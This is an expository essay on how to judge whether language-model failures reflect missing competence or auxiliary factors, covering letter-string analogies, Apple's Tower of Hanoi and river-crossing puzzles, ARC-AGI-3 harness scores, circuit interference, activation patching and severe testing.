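However, the two versions differed in more than their ability to count. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer. They gave the version with code no such instruction, and it usually wrote out a long chain of thought. When it refused to answer because the pattern seemed too uncertain, they had it try again until it answered. The version with code may therefore have done better because it had room to reason, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from counting. A fairer control would have let GPT-4 reason at length without code.

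### Which steps are analogy

In one puzzle with the shuffled alphabet, "x y l" becomes "x y k," and the solver has to change "k w b" in the same way. The relevant part of the alphabet is x y l k w b f. The solution can be divided into five steps.

| Step | Result | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Compare "x y l" with "x y k" | Only the last letter changed | Analogy |
| Find l and k in the alphabet | k comes right after l | Tracking positions |
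| Describe the change as a rule | Replace the last letter with the next one | Analogy |
| Apply the rule to "k w b" | b has to change | Analogy |
| Find b in the alphabet | f comes right after b | Tracking positions |

The answer is "k w f." A solver using the normal alphabet would read the change from l to k as a step backwards, change b to a, and answer "k w a." That answer is wrong, but the analogy is sound. Someone who answered "k w k" would have followed the simpler rule of replacing the last letter with k.

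Neither tracking step in this puzzle requires counting. The solver only has to find b in the list and read the letter after it, which is close to what an induction head does when it copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT models for the letter before or after a given letter in each shuffled alphabet, and the models were usually right. So an inability to find neighbouring letters can't explain most of the failures on puzzles with steps of one. The models might still have lost track when they had to combine these lookups with the rest of the puzzle.

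Counting is a more plausible obstacle when the step is two letters. If "x y l" becomes "x y w," the solver has to notice that w is two places after l, and then move two places from b, past f, to reach z. Both people and GPT-4 without code found these puzzles harder. Millière and Rathkopf accept that people also have to keep track of how far to move, but suggest that this may not hold them back if they can see the alphabet while they work. GPT-4 also had the alphabet in its prompt, so the difference must be in how reliably people and GPT-4 can use it.

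Whether tracking positions is separate from analogy depends on the step. The last step looks auxiliary, because by then the solver has found the rule and knows which letter to change. Someone who fails there resembles a person who understands "puppy is to dog as kitten is to …" but can't remember the word "cat." In the second step, though, the solver discovers the relation between the two strings by finding that k comes right after l, and discovering relations is central to reasoning by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell wanted to test whether the ability extends beyond familiar material, so someone who can't do this step with an unfamiliar alphabet is missing part of what they were testing for.

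Webb and colleagues can reply that people's ability to use analogies also varies with how well they know a subject, and nobody concludes that a chemist who is lost in a legal analogy can't reason by analogy. That is fair when knowledge is missing, but a shuffled alphabet requires no outside knowledge, since the puzzle supplies the whole order. Printing each letter's position beside it, as in x1 y2 l3 k4, would better separate the two explanations. A model could then work out how far apart two letters are without counting, but would still have to notice that the distance matters and apply it to the new string. If GPT-4 could solve the puzzles in this form without code, the obstacle in the original version was probably counting. The experiments in this exchange used GPT-3 and GPT-4, so even a clear answer about them would not show what later models can do.

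## Failures caused by limited computation or interfering circuits

In the letter-string experiment, GPT-4 without code was at a disadvantage because it had to count unaided and answer at once, without writing out any working. Counting is an extra task, so it can be an auxiliary demand. Having no room for working is what Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck, a limit on how much computation a model may do while answering. A bottleneck restricts the resources for the main task rather than adding a second one, as when a student can solve a maths problem with pen and paper but not in her head.

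Whether the restriction is unfair depends on what the test is for. A teacher testing mental arithmetic has good reason to take away scratch paper. But if the teacher wants to know whether a student understands algebra, a failure without paper is much weaker evidence that the student doesn't.

### What a model can compute before it answers

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A layer can process many tokens at once, but it can build only on the results of earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it produces a token, however hard the question is.

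Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups, swaps the cups many times and describes each swap in writing. The coin's position after the tenth swap depends on its position after the ninth. A model that has to name the final cup immediately must track every swap in one pass through its layers, which may not be possible if the sequence is long. If it writes down the coin's position after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

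Merrill and Sabharwal studied this limit mathematically in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Millière and Rathkopf summarize the result: a transformer can't solve many sequential reasoning problems in a single pass, but in theory each further token it writes extends what it can compute. This answers part of Katzir's argument that extra time makes no difference to a model, because extra time can help, though only if the model uses it to write more tokens.

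Such a theorem concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and experiments are needed to show whether a particular model uses its chain of thought well. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), varied the number of tokens a reasoning model could use for working before it answered. Allowing more tokens improved its performance on difficult maths and science tests. Since the same model can fail with a short chain of thought and succeed with a longer one, Millière and Rathkopf think it premature to infer incompetence from a failure with few tokens. The result doesn't explain why a model still gets some questions wrong when it can use many tokens.

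A written chain of thought also requires the model to put its steps into words, so an experiment that varies the chain's length changes more than the amount of computation. Geiping and colleagues avoided this complication in *Scaling Up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) by building a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before producing a token. Its scores on reasoning tests improved when they allowed more repetitions.

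Millière and Rathkopf ran this model on sentences from WinoGrande, a test of common sense. In one, somebody makes mini lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars "because the ___ were too big." The choice is between "glow sticks" and "jars". After a few internal steps, the model gave "jars" the higher probability, although jars that were too big would be a reason to get smaller ones. With more steps, "glow sticks" became the dominant answer.

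The weights and the sentence stayed the same, so the extra steps must have caused the change. But a single sentence with two possible answers is only an illustration, because a model that did not understand the sentence might also switch answers. The improvement Geiping and colleagues found across whole tests is better evidence that more computation helps.

### Where Apple's models failed

The dispute over Apple's puzzles is partly about whether this kind of bottleneck caused the models' collapse. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) allowed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Opus and Lawsen estimate that each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. The table compares this estimate with where Apple's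 researchers found the first wrong move.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit | First wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | Around move 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Sometimes before move 50 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | Not in the revised paper |

The token limit leaves room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where about 25 complete lists of moves would fit. The models also needed tokens for their working, and the prompt told them to include full lists of moves in it. Shojaee and colleagues report, however, that the models mostly stayed well below the limit. The researchers have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the paper, and the collapse remains.

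The first version of the reply gave a different estimate because it assumed that a model would write out the whole list so far at every step, which requires about 5 × 4ⁿ tokens. Seven disks would then take about 82,000 tokens, and the limit would explain the collapse almost exactly. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. The revised version corrects this and states that the collapse comes well before the limit.

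Opus and Lawsen now suggest that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. They quote an answer from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This could explain why the models used fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles. Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, considers the drop a sign of good judgment, since writing out thousands of moves makes mistakes more likely. But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Apple's researchers found wrong moves near the start of the lists.

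### Small slips in long lists

A model can get a long list of moves wrong even if every move is easy. Opus and Lawsen point out that if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ. The same formula applies to moves. A model that makes 99.7% of its moves correctly, whatever the size of the puzzle, would solve the Tower of Hanoi 91% of the time with five disks, 46% with eight and only 5% with ten. The falling scores would look like a breakdown in reasoning, even though the model was equally accurate on every move.

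Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate per move, though. If half the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 45, the error rate would be about 1.5% per move. At that rate, a model would also fail about 38% of the time on five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. Larger puzzles must therefore have made individual moves less reliable, in addition to requiring more of them.

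Some errors could occur because a program samples its tokens at random and sometimes draws an improbable one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always use the most probable token. Its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with the usual random sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Unlucky draws therefore did not cause the collapse.

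Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the position it had reached and asked for the next few. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, starting to struggle at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

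This experiment used only one model and ten attempts per size. One mistake at any stage also still ruined the attempt, so the problem of accumulated slips remained. But it is good evidence that the length of a single answer was not the main obstacle.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also put a solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at roughly the same point. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, not just finding a strategy. This is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method gives the moves directly. It is less convincing for the second puzzle they tried, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides, because the method supplied there was a trial-and-error search. A model that followed it still had to explore dead ends and backtrack.

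Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although they admit they ran too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

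Both results can be right, because the models could reproduce the general method as code but couldn't reliably carry it out in text. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of a method, the long list of moves is an auxiliary demand. If it is meant to measure the ability to follow a procedure exactly over hundreds of steps, the failures at eight disks are direct evidence against the models that Apple tested, and the output limit doesn't excuse them.

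### The impossible river crossings

The criticism of Apple's River Crossing puzzle is much stronger. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but no more. With a four-person boat, it can be solved for any number.

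Shojaee and colleagues at Apple originally tested river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held only three, so they counted models as failing puzzles that were impossible to solve. A perfect reasoner would have got the same score, so these failures were due to neither a bottleneck nor an auxiliary demand. The revised paper leaves these puzzles out, but it describes the problem as a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and doesn't plainly state that they were impossible. The researchers add that their main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. A three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and the first mistake could come as early as the fourth.

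When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, and it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. It did worst with four and five pairs and a three-person boat. The failures at three pairs therefore can't be due to a general limit of reasoning models.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle can be solved by repeating the same round trip. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings, so the result still shows that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the routine is simple. Length can't explain the model's failures at four or five pairs, because those solutions are much shorter.

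Marcus dismisses the reply as "an error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. He is right about the errors, the most important of which concerned the token limit. But the impossible crossings the reply identified were a real fault in the experiment, as Kellogg (2025) also recognized in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*.

Later models haven't settled the wider argument. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's paper, and that later research found such models passing reasoning tests through superficial shortcuts. The medals show that reasoning models can solve very hard problems, but not what went wrong at eight disks.

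### Two scores for the same model

A more recent dispute concerns how much of its earlier work a model can keep. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of 135 hand-made games without instructions. Players have to infer the rules from sparse feedback and use what they learn on one level to solve the next. A model plays through a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and the game and determines what the model can carry over from one request to the next.

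ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on September 3, 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

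OpenAI had already published its interpretation of such gaps in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. The model's score tripled when OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. On this interpretation, the Standard harness hides an ability that the model already has.

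TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead attributes the gap to the harness. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score on the Standard harness.

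The warning is correct, but the headline goes too far, because both the harness and the model made a difference. ARC Prize says the adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work and contributes no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize also observed that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Even if the harness tripled Sol's 7.8%, Sol would still be far behind Astra.

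Where Astra succeeded on both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW. The model did more work on the Standard harness and got a worse result, probably because it had to reconstruct things it had already figured out. A simple shortage of computation therefore doesn't explain the gap, and more thinking can't close it if the results are lost before the next request.

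Astra's lower score, from the Standard harness, shows a real weakness if deciding what to write down is part of learning a new game. If that is only bookkeeping, the higher score better reflects Astra's competence, particularly since human players keep their memories between moves. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard harness as neutral between providers, which makes it better for comparing companies' models, but equal conditions may still hold all of them back.

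### Circuits that interfere with each other

Millière and Rathkopf call the third auxiliary factor mechanistic interference, in which one process inside the model suppresses the output of another that would give the right answer. They compare it to a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other get in the way. Better conditions can't remove this obstacle because it is inside the model.

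Their main example comes from Nanda and colleagues' *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), which studied transformers that learned modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a maximum, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A network trains on some of the possible sums and then has to solve others.

The network first memorized the answers to its training sums, which did not help with new ones. It then formed a circuit that could work out any sum, but its score on new sums stayed low because the memorized answers still influenced its output. In the last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call "cleanup", further training removed the memorized answers, so they no longer interfered with the general circuit.

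A simplified example with invented numbers shows how leftover memorization can override a correct circuit. Suppose the network faces the new sum 9 + 5 modulo 12, and its general circuit adds 4 points to the score for the correct answer, "2". Leftover memorization, which fits only the training sums, adds 6 points to the score for "7". After softmax, "7" is about seven times as probable as "2", so the network answers incorrectly. Without the leftover memorization, "2" would be about 55 times as probable as "7". A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that the network couldn't add, even after the general circuit had formed.

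*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several circuits for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cruder circuit could make a better one less accurate. This has not been shown to cause failures, since networks that have finished learning modular addition do it well. All of this evidence comes from networks that learned a single arithmetic task. It shows that interference can happen in a transformer, but not how often it explains a large language model's mistakes.

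### Whether interference is just fragile competence

In the published version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf added a possible objection, that they are being too charitable. If old memorized answers can stop a network from adding, perhaps its ability to add is simply fragile. They reply that researchers can separate the competent circuit from the process that interferes with it. They claim only that the network contains a general mechanism whose function researchers can isolate, even if something else sometimes suppresses its output.

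Separability rebuts the objection that the network has no general method and gets some sums right by luck. It doesn't fully rebut the objection that the network is fragile, because a separable mechanism can still be easy to disrupt. Similarly, a mechanic could take the engine out of a car and show that it runs, but the car still can't be driven if its gearbox is broken.

The disagreement is about whether the competence belongs to the whole network or to a circuit within it. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a capacity of the system, and the memorized answers are part of the system. Removing them therefore changes the network being tested, whereas moving an anxious student to a quieter room changes only the test conditions. Their definition of fair conditions allows the removal, since it excludes any impediment from auxiliary factors, including internal ones. But without a further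 restriction, a network could count as competent at addition because of a circuit that never affects its answers.

A modest restriction would require that the circuit sometimes determines the unaltered network's answer. We say the bilingual child knows a word because she uses it correctly on other occasions. If a half-trained network gets some new sums right, but gets them wrong when the general circuit is switched off, it can already add to some extent, though unreliably. If the circuit never determines the answer to any sum, it is more accurate to say that the network contains a mechanism for addition than that it can add.

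## Telling an auxiliary cause from a missing competence

Defenders of language models have blamed failures on awkward questions, shuffled alphabets, too little room to work out an answer, and leftover memorization. A sceptic can fairly ask whether any failure would count against a model. A determined defender can always suggest another auxiliary factor, and if a claim of competence is compatible with every possible failure, no experiment can test it.

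But an auxiliary factor only weakens the evidence from a failure, by an amount that depends on how often the factor would make a competent system fail. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

P(competent | fails) = P(competent) × P(fails | competent) / P(fails)

In an invented example, an evaluator initially gives a system a 50% chance of being competent. An incompetent system fails the test 95% of the time and otherwise passes by luck. If an auxiliary demand makes a competent system fail 40% of the time, one failure lowers the probability of competence to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.475), or about 30%. If the evaluator had removed the demand first, so that a competent system failed only 5% of the time, the same failure would have lowered it to 5%.

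| How often a competent system fails | Probability of competence after one failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 5% |

The sceptic is right about the top row. If a competent system would fail as often as an incompetent one, neither a failure nor a pass is evidence about competence, so a defender who uses this excuse has to give up the test altogether. In every other row, a failure is some evidence against competence, even though the excuse is a good one.

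Repeating the test is a poor substitute for removing the demand. A second failure lowers the probability that the system is competent from 30% to 15% if the demand makes competent systems fail at random, but barely changes it if the demand makes the same systems fail every time.

An excuse also implies a prediction. If models failed on shuffled alphabets because they had to count, they should do better when they don't have to. If they don't do better, counting no longer excuses the failures. The defender can name another cause, but each task demand that researchers remove leaves less reason to expect a competent system to fail. Merely suggesting that some other factor might exist gives no reason to expect failure.

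Firestone describes the standard that developmental psychologists already apply. A researcher who wants to draw strong conclusions from a difference between infants and adults must either run experiments that allow for the infants' limitations or argue that those limitations don't matter, but doesn't have to rule out every imaginable excuse.

He also gives an example of a failure that met this standard. Kim and two colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on puzzles with simple abstract shapes. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such puzzle, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

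Firestone looked for an auxiliary cause that could explain the networks' failure and found none. The networks and the people had the same two answers to choose from, sharpness of vision made no difference, and the images were not tailored to people, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that these networks really did differ from people, but allowed that another test might prove him wrong. His conclusion applies only to the kinds of network that Kim's team trained.

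### Checking the test before the model

Psychologists have worked out much of the method for separating an auxiliary cause from a missing competence. In an article that Georgia Tech (2025) announced, the cognitive scientist Anna Ivanova sets out 14 considerations for designing and interpreting studies of language models' cognitive abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends borrowing from research on children, whom the psychologist Michael Frank compares to an alien intelligence that his field has studied for years. It makes sense to check the test itself first, since that is usually easiest.

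SWE-bench Verified is a set of software problems in which automatic test cases are used to check whether a model's solution works. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed test cases. Some of these test cases rejected correct solutions. A model's failure on such a problem is as weak evidence about its ability as a failure on one of Apple's impossible river crossings. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the problems where faults were most likely to show up.

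Scoring can also go wrong when the questions are sound. GPT-4 once seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* attributes the apparent decline to a superficial change in how the model formatted its code, which the scoring could not handle.

Even with good scoring, one wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because the cause could be ambiguous wording, a chance slip or a misread answer. The paper instead looks for stable patterns across groups of similar items.

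### Changing one thing at a time

If the test is sound, the next step is to vary the suspected demand without changing the capacity being tested. According to Harding and Sharadin, Mirchandani and colleagues did this with abstract visual puzzles. They changed how the program split the puzzles into tokens, and the models' scores improved significantly. The puzzles were the same, so the old way of splitting them must have caused some of the failures.

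An auxiliary cause can be hard to tell from a missing competence because removing one demand may also help the model in other ways. Giving GPT-4 code for the letter-string analogies, for example, also gave it room to reason. Testing the demand on its own is useful too. A model that can solve analogies in a familiar alphabet but can't work with a new one probably failed the combined puzzle because of the alphabet. A model that can do both separately but still fails the combination is harder to judge, since combining abilities may be part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

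Evaluators comparing machines with people also need to match the conditions. Firestone proposes three ways to do this, one of which is to give machines human limitations. Elsayed and colleagues designed adversarial images to fool networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. To make those networks classify a cat as a dog, the changes had to add dog-like features that people could see too, and people who saw the images briefly also tended to answer "dog". Some of the difference between people and networks on adversarial images therefore comes from the eye rather than from how each classifies its input.

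He next proposes giving people the machines' limitations, as he and Zhou did when they made people choose from a network's list of labels. How well people agreed with the network depended heavily on which alternatives the researchers offered.

Equal conditions can themselves be unfair, in which case Firestone recommends giving each side a task that suits it. For example, psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and children stickers, because stickers don't reward rats. Ullman and colleagues tested people to find the smallest patches of photographs in which they could still recognize an object. When the patches shrank below this size, people's accuracy fell sharply, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. When Funke and colleagues instead chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also fell sharply.

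Firestone accepts that needing different patches is a real difference, but thinks it is a less important one. This approach could let researchers keep adjusting the task until the machine looks human. They can guard against this by adjusting the task as freely for humans as for machines, and by reporting the versions on which the machine still did badly.

Comparisons between models raise the same problem. Harding and Sharadin object to using one prompt for every model, because a prompt that suits one may hinder another. They would compare each model's results under the conditions in which it does best. Their approach is a reason to look at both harnesses in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's scores.

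### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests may still not show whether a model failed because it lacks the competence or because an auxiliary cause interfered. Millière and Rathkopf think that studies of a network's internal workings are "uniquely suited" to deciding this, because researchers can in principle find out whether a competent circuit is absent or suppressed.

A common method is activation patching. Activations are the numbers a component of the network computes for a given input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations while the model reads this sentence. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of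 "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

An evaluator could apply this to a failure by copying activations from a version of the task that the model passes into one that it fails. If the right answer appeared, it would be tempting to conclude that the model had the competence all along. Makelov and colleagues show why that conclusion can be wrong when researchers replace only part of a component's activations, along one chosen direction v:

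patched activation = original activation + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B measure how far the activations for the two sentences, A and B, point along v.

Suppose a component's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for the sentence about the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the one about the Colosseum, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it were positive, but it is 0 for both sentences. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum, and the component normally has no effect on the answer.

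Now the researchers patch along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations for the two sentences differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the Colosseum's activations, changing them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number is now positive, and the model outputs "Paris". The patch has switched on a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use for either sentence, even though the researchers seem to have found where the model stores its knowledge of landmarks.

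Anyone who examined the first number in this example could tell which landmark the model had read about, yet the number doesn't affect what the model writes. Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge that researchers can decode a feature or circuit from a network even if it contributes little to what the network does. Finding information inside a failing model therefore does not by itself show that the model can use it.

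Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in real language models, both in a task that requires tracking names in a sentence and in the recall of facts. They present evidence that it is common. The illusion may also explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing weights where the model did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching, though. Earlier work had already traced the circuit for the name task, so they knew where to look, and they found a direction that did carry the information. They confirmed its role with further experiments rather than relying only on the changed answer.

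Interventions can mislead in the other direction too. McGrath and colleagues, whose work Makelov's team cites, found that when researchers disable one component of a language model, a normally inactive one may take over its role. The model's answers then barely change, so the disabled component wrongly appears unimportant.

An evaluator who claims that a competent circuit lies behind a failure should show more than one successful patch. The claim is much stronger if the circuit also affects the answers that the untouched model gets right. Firestone adds that researchers have learned a great deal about strange machine errors from behavioural experiments, and he thinks a mixture of methods is probably best. His view seems to fit the evidence so far better than Millière and Rathkopf's "uniquely suited", particularly since they also warn about features that a network doesn't use.

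### Saying in advance what would count

Researchers can protect all of these checks from wishful thinking by stating beforehand which result they would accept as evidence of a missing competence. In the dispute over analogies, both sides could have agreed on a pass mark for puzzles with each letter's position printed beside it. A score below that mark would then have counted against the models, and nobody could have dismissed it with an excuse invented afterwards.

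Without such a limit, the unfalsifiability objection returns in a more precise form. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and anything else that surrounds the model. No one can test every possible prompt, so repeated failures can't prove that none would work.

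A practical answer is to fix the amount of searching in advance and report the result as what that much searching could bring out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds a similar limit into its definition of capability. A problem falls within a model's reliable capability only if the model's chance of solving it within a limited computational budget is above a set threshold. The threshold also excludes lucky guesses, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can't be relied on to solve it.

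### When help supplies the ability

Examples, tools and extra training can turn a failure into a success either by uncovering an ability the model already had or by providing one it lacked. A calculator lets people who can't multiply pass a multiplication test, whereas an explanation of what the "×" sign means helps only those who can already multiply. Good help makes competent systems fail less often without making incompetent ones pass. To check this, researchers can give the same help to a system they know lacks the ability, if they can find one, and see whether it passes too.

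Harding and Sharadin's condition that the model has to try is a more general way to separate these cases. In their sense, a model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't assume that models have intentions. One test is whether the answer changes when the numbers change but not when only the wording does.

Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57. But it would give the same answer for 24 and 34, so it wasn't adding, and its success is no evidence that it can add. Failures can be uninformative for the same reason. A model that refuses to write a phishing email hasn't tried to write one, so the refusal doesn't show that it can't.

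On this account, different kinds of help do different things:

- A few examples in the prompt can, among other things, get the model to attempt the right task.
- A chain of thought doesn't change which task the model attempts, but makes success more likely.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, changes the network's weights and so produces a new model. If it takes very little computation compared with the original training, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

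How we treat fine-tuning matters for one of Firestone's own examples. Many image classifiers rely on texture, so they label a cat-shaped object with an elephant's skin "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose texture gave no clue to the category, and these networks relied on shape. Firestone concludes that networks could have used shape all along but had never needed to. The experiment shows that this type of network can learn to use shape, but not that networks trained on ordinary photographs already could, unless a little extra training would have been enough.

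How to treat tools depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model, but they would include equipment that stays the same in every evaluation. If a company always supplies its model with a code interpreter, it is reasonable to test the two together. The result is then evidence about the pair, and weaker evidence about what the network could do alone.

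Their procedure can overrate a model whose failures come from real incompetence. Evaluators discard every answer on which the model didn't try, and score it on the rest. But a model that can't add may give answers that have little to do with the numbers in the question, and evaluators would discard these as non-attempts. If they discard 90 of its 100 answers and 9 of the remaining 10 are correct, the model scores 90% even though it got only 9% of the questions right.

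Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence is weaker when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and they want evaluators to decide in advance how to test whether a model is trying. Evaluators should also report how many answers they discarded. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by saying the model wasn't trying.

### Successes that prove little

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. In a 2023 paper on severe testing, they argued that researchers often conclude that a neural network is like the human mind from evidence that could hardly have shown otherwise. Under the principle of severe testing, which Mayo explains in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

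The same arithmetic applies to passes as to failures. If a shortcut lets incompetent systems pass a test 60% of the time, and competent ones pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability that a system is competent from 50% to only 61%. If researchers block the shortcut and incompetent systems then pass just 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 95%.

Mayo describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to sort objects from labelled examples. The categories depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which was on top, and the networks seemed to do as well as people. Then the researchers swapped the positions of the parts. People put the altered objects in a different category, but the networks did not, because they had learned to recognize the parts alone. Success on the original objects could not have revealed this, since their parts were enough to identify the category.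 The failure on the altered objects does not show whether the networks could learn to use the arrangement if the parts were no longer enough.

Language models can take shortcuts too. Harding and Sharadin describe BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that simple rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, could explain much of its success. Its performance dropped on sentences where these rules gave the wrong answer.

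In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers criticizes Centaur, a model that predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. He and his colleagues changed the materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. It would also produce reaction times of one millisecond. This is strong evidence against Centaur as a model of human memory, but it doesn't show a lack of competence, since Centaur remembered more digits than people can. Severe tests of a model's similarity to people therefore require different experiments from severe tests of its ability.

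Bowers blames reviewers and editors, who he says prefer papers that report similarities between networks and people. His evidence is mostly examples of reviews and rejections, including those of his own work, so it can't show how common the preference is. The bias he describes is the opposite of the one that Millière and Rathkopf see in research on language models. Both views could be correct, because he is mainly concerned with networks as models of the mind and brain, while they are concerned with what language models can do.

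One journal rejected the criticism of Centaur by Bowers and his team, partly because different training might change the result. Bowers replied that another model might well succeed, but the published one did not. His reply also applies to people who excuse a model's failure by pointing to its successor. Better training may produce a competent model later, but the lack of it is not an auxiliary factor that kept the earlier model from showing what it could do.

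## Mechanistic chauvinism: rejecting solutions that are not humanlike

Even if a model passes a severe test, an evaluator may deny that it has the ability being tested because it doesn't work the way a person does. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up with the slogan "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds." They distinguish it from anthropofabulation because it concerns how a system reaches its answers. A mechanistic chauvinist may set a modest standard, agree that the model meets it, and still deny that the model is competent.

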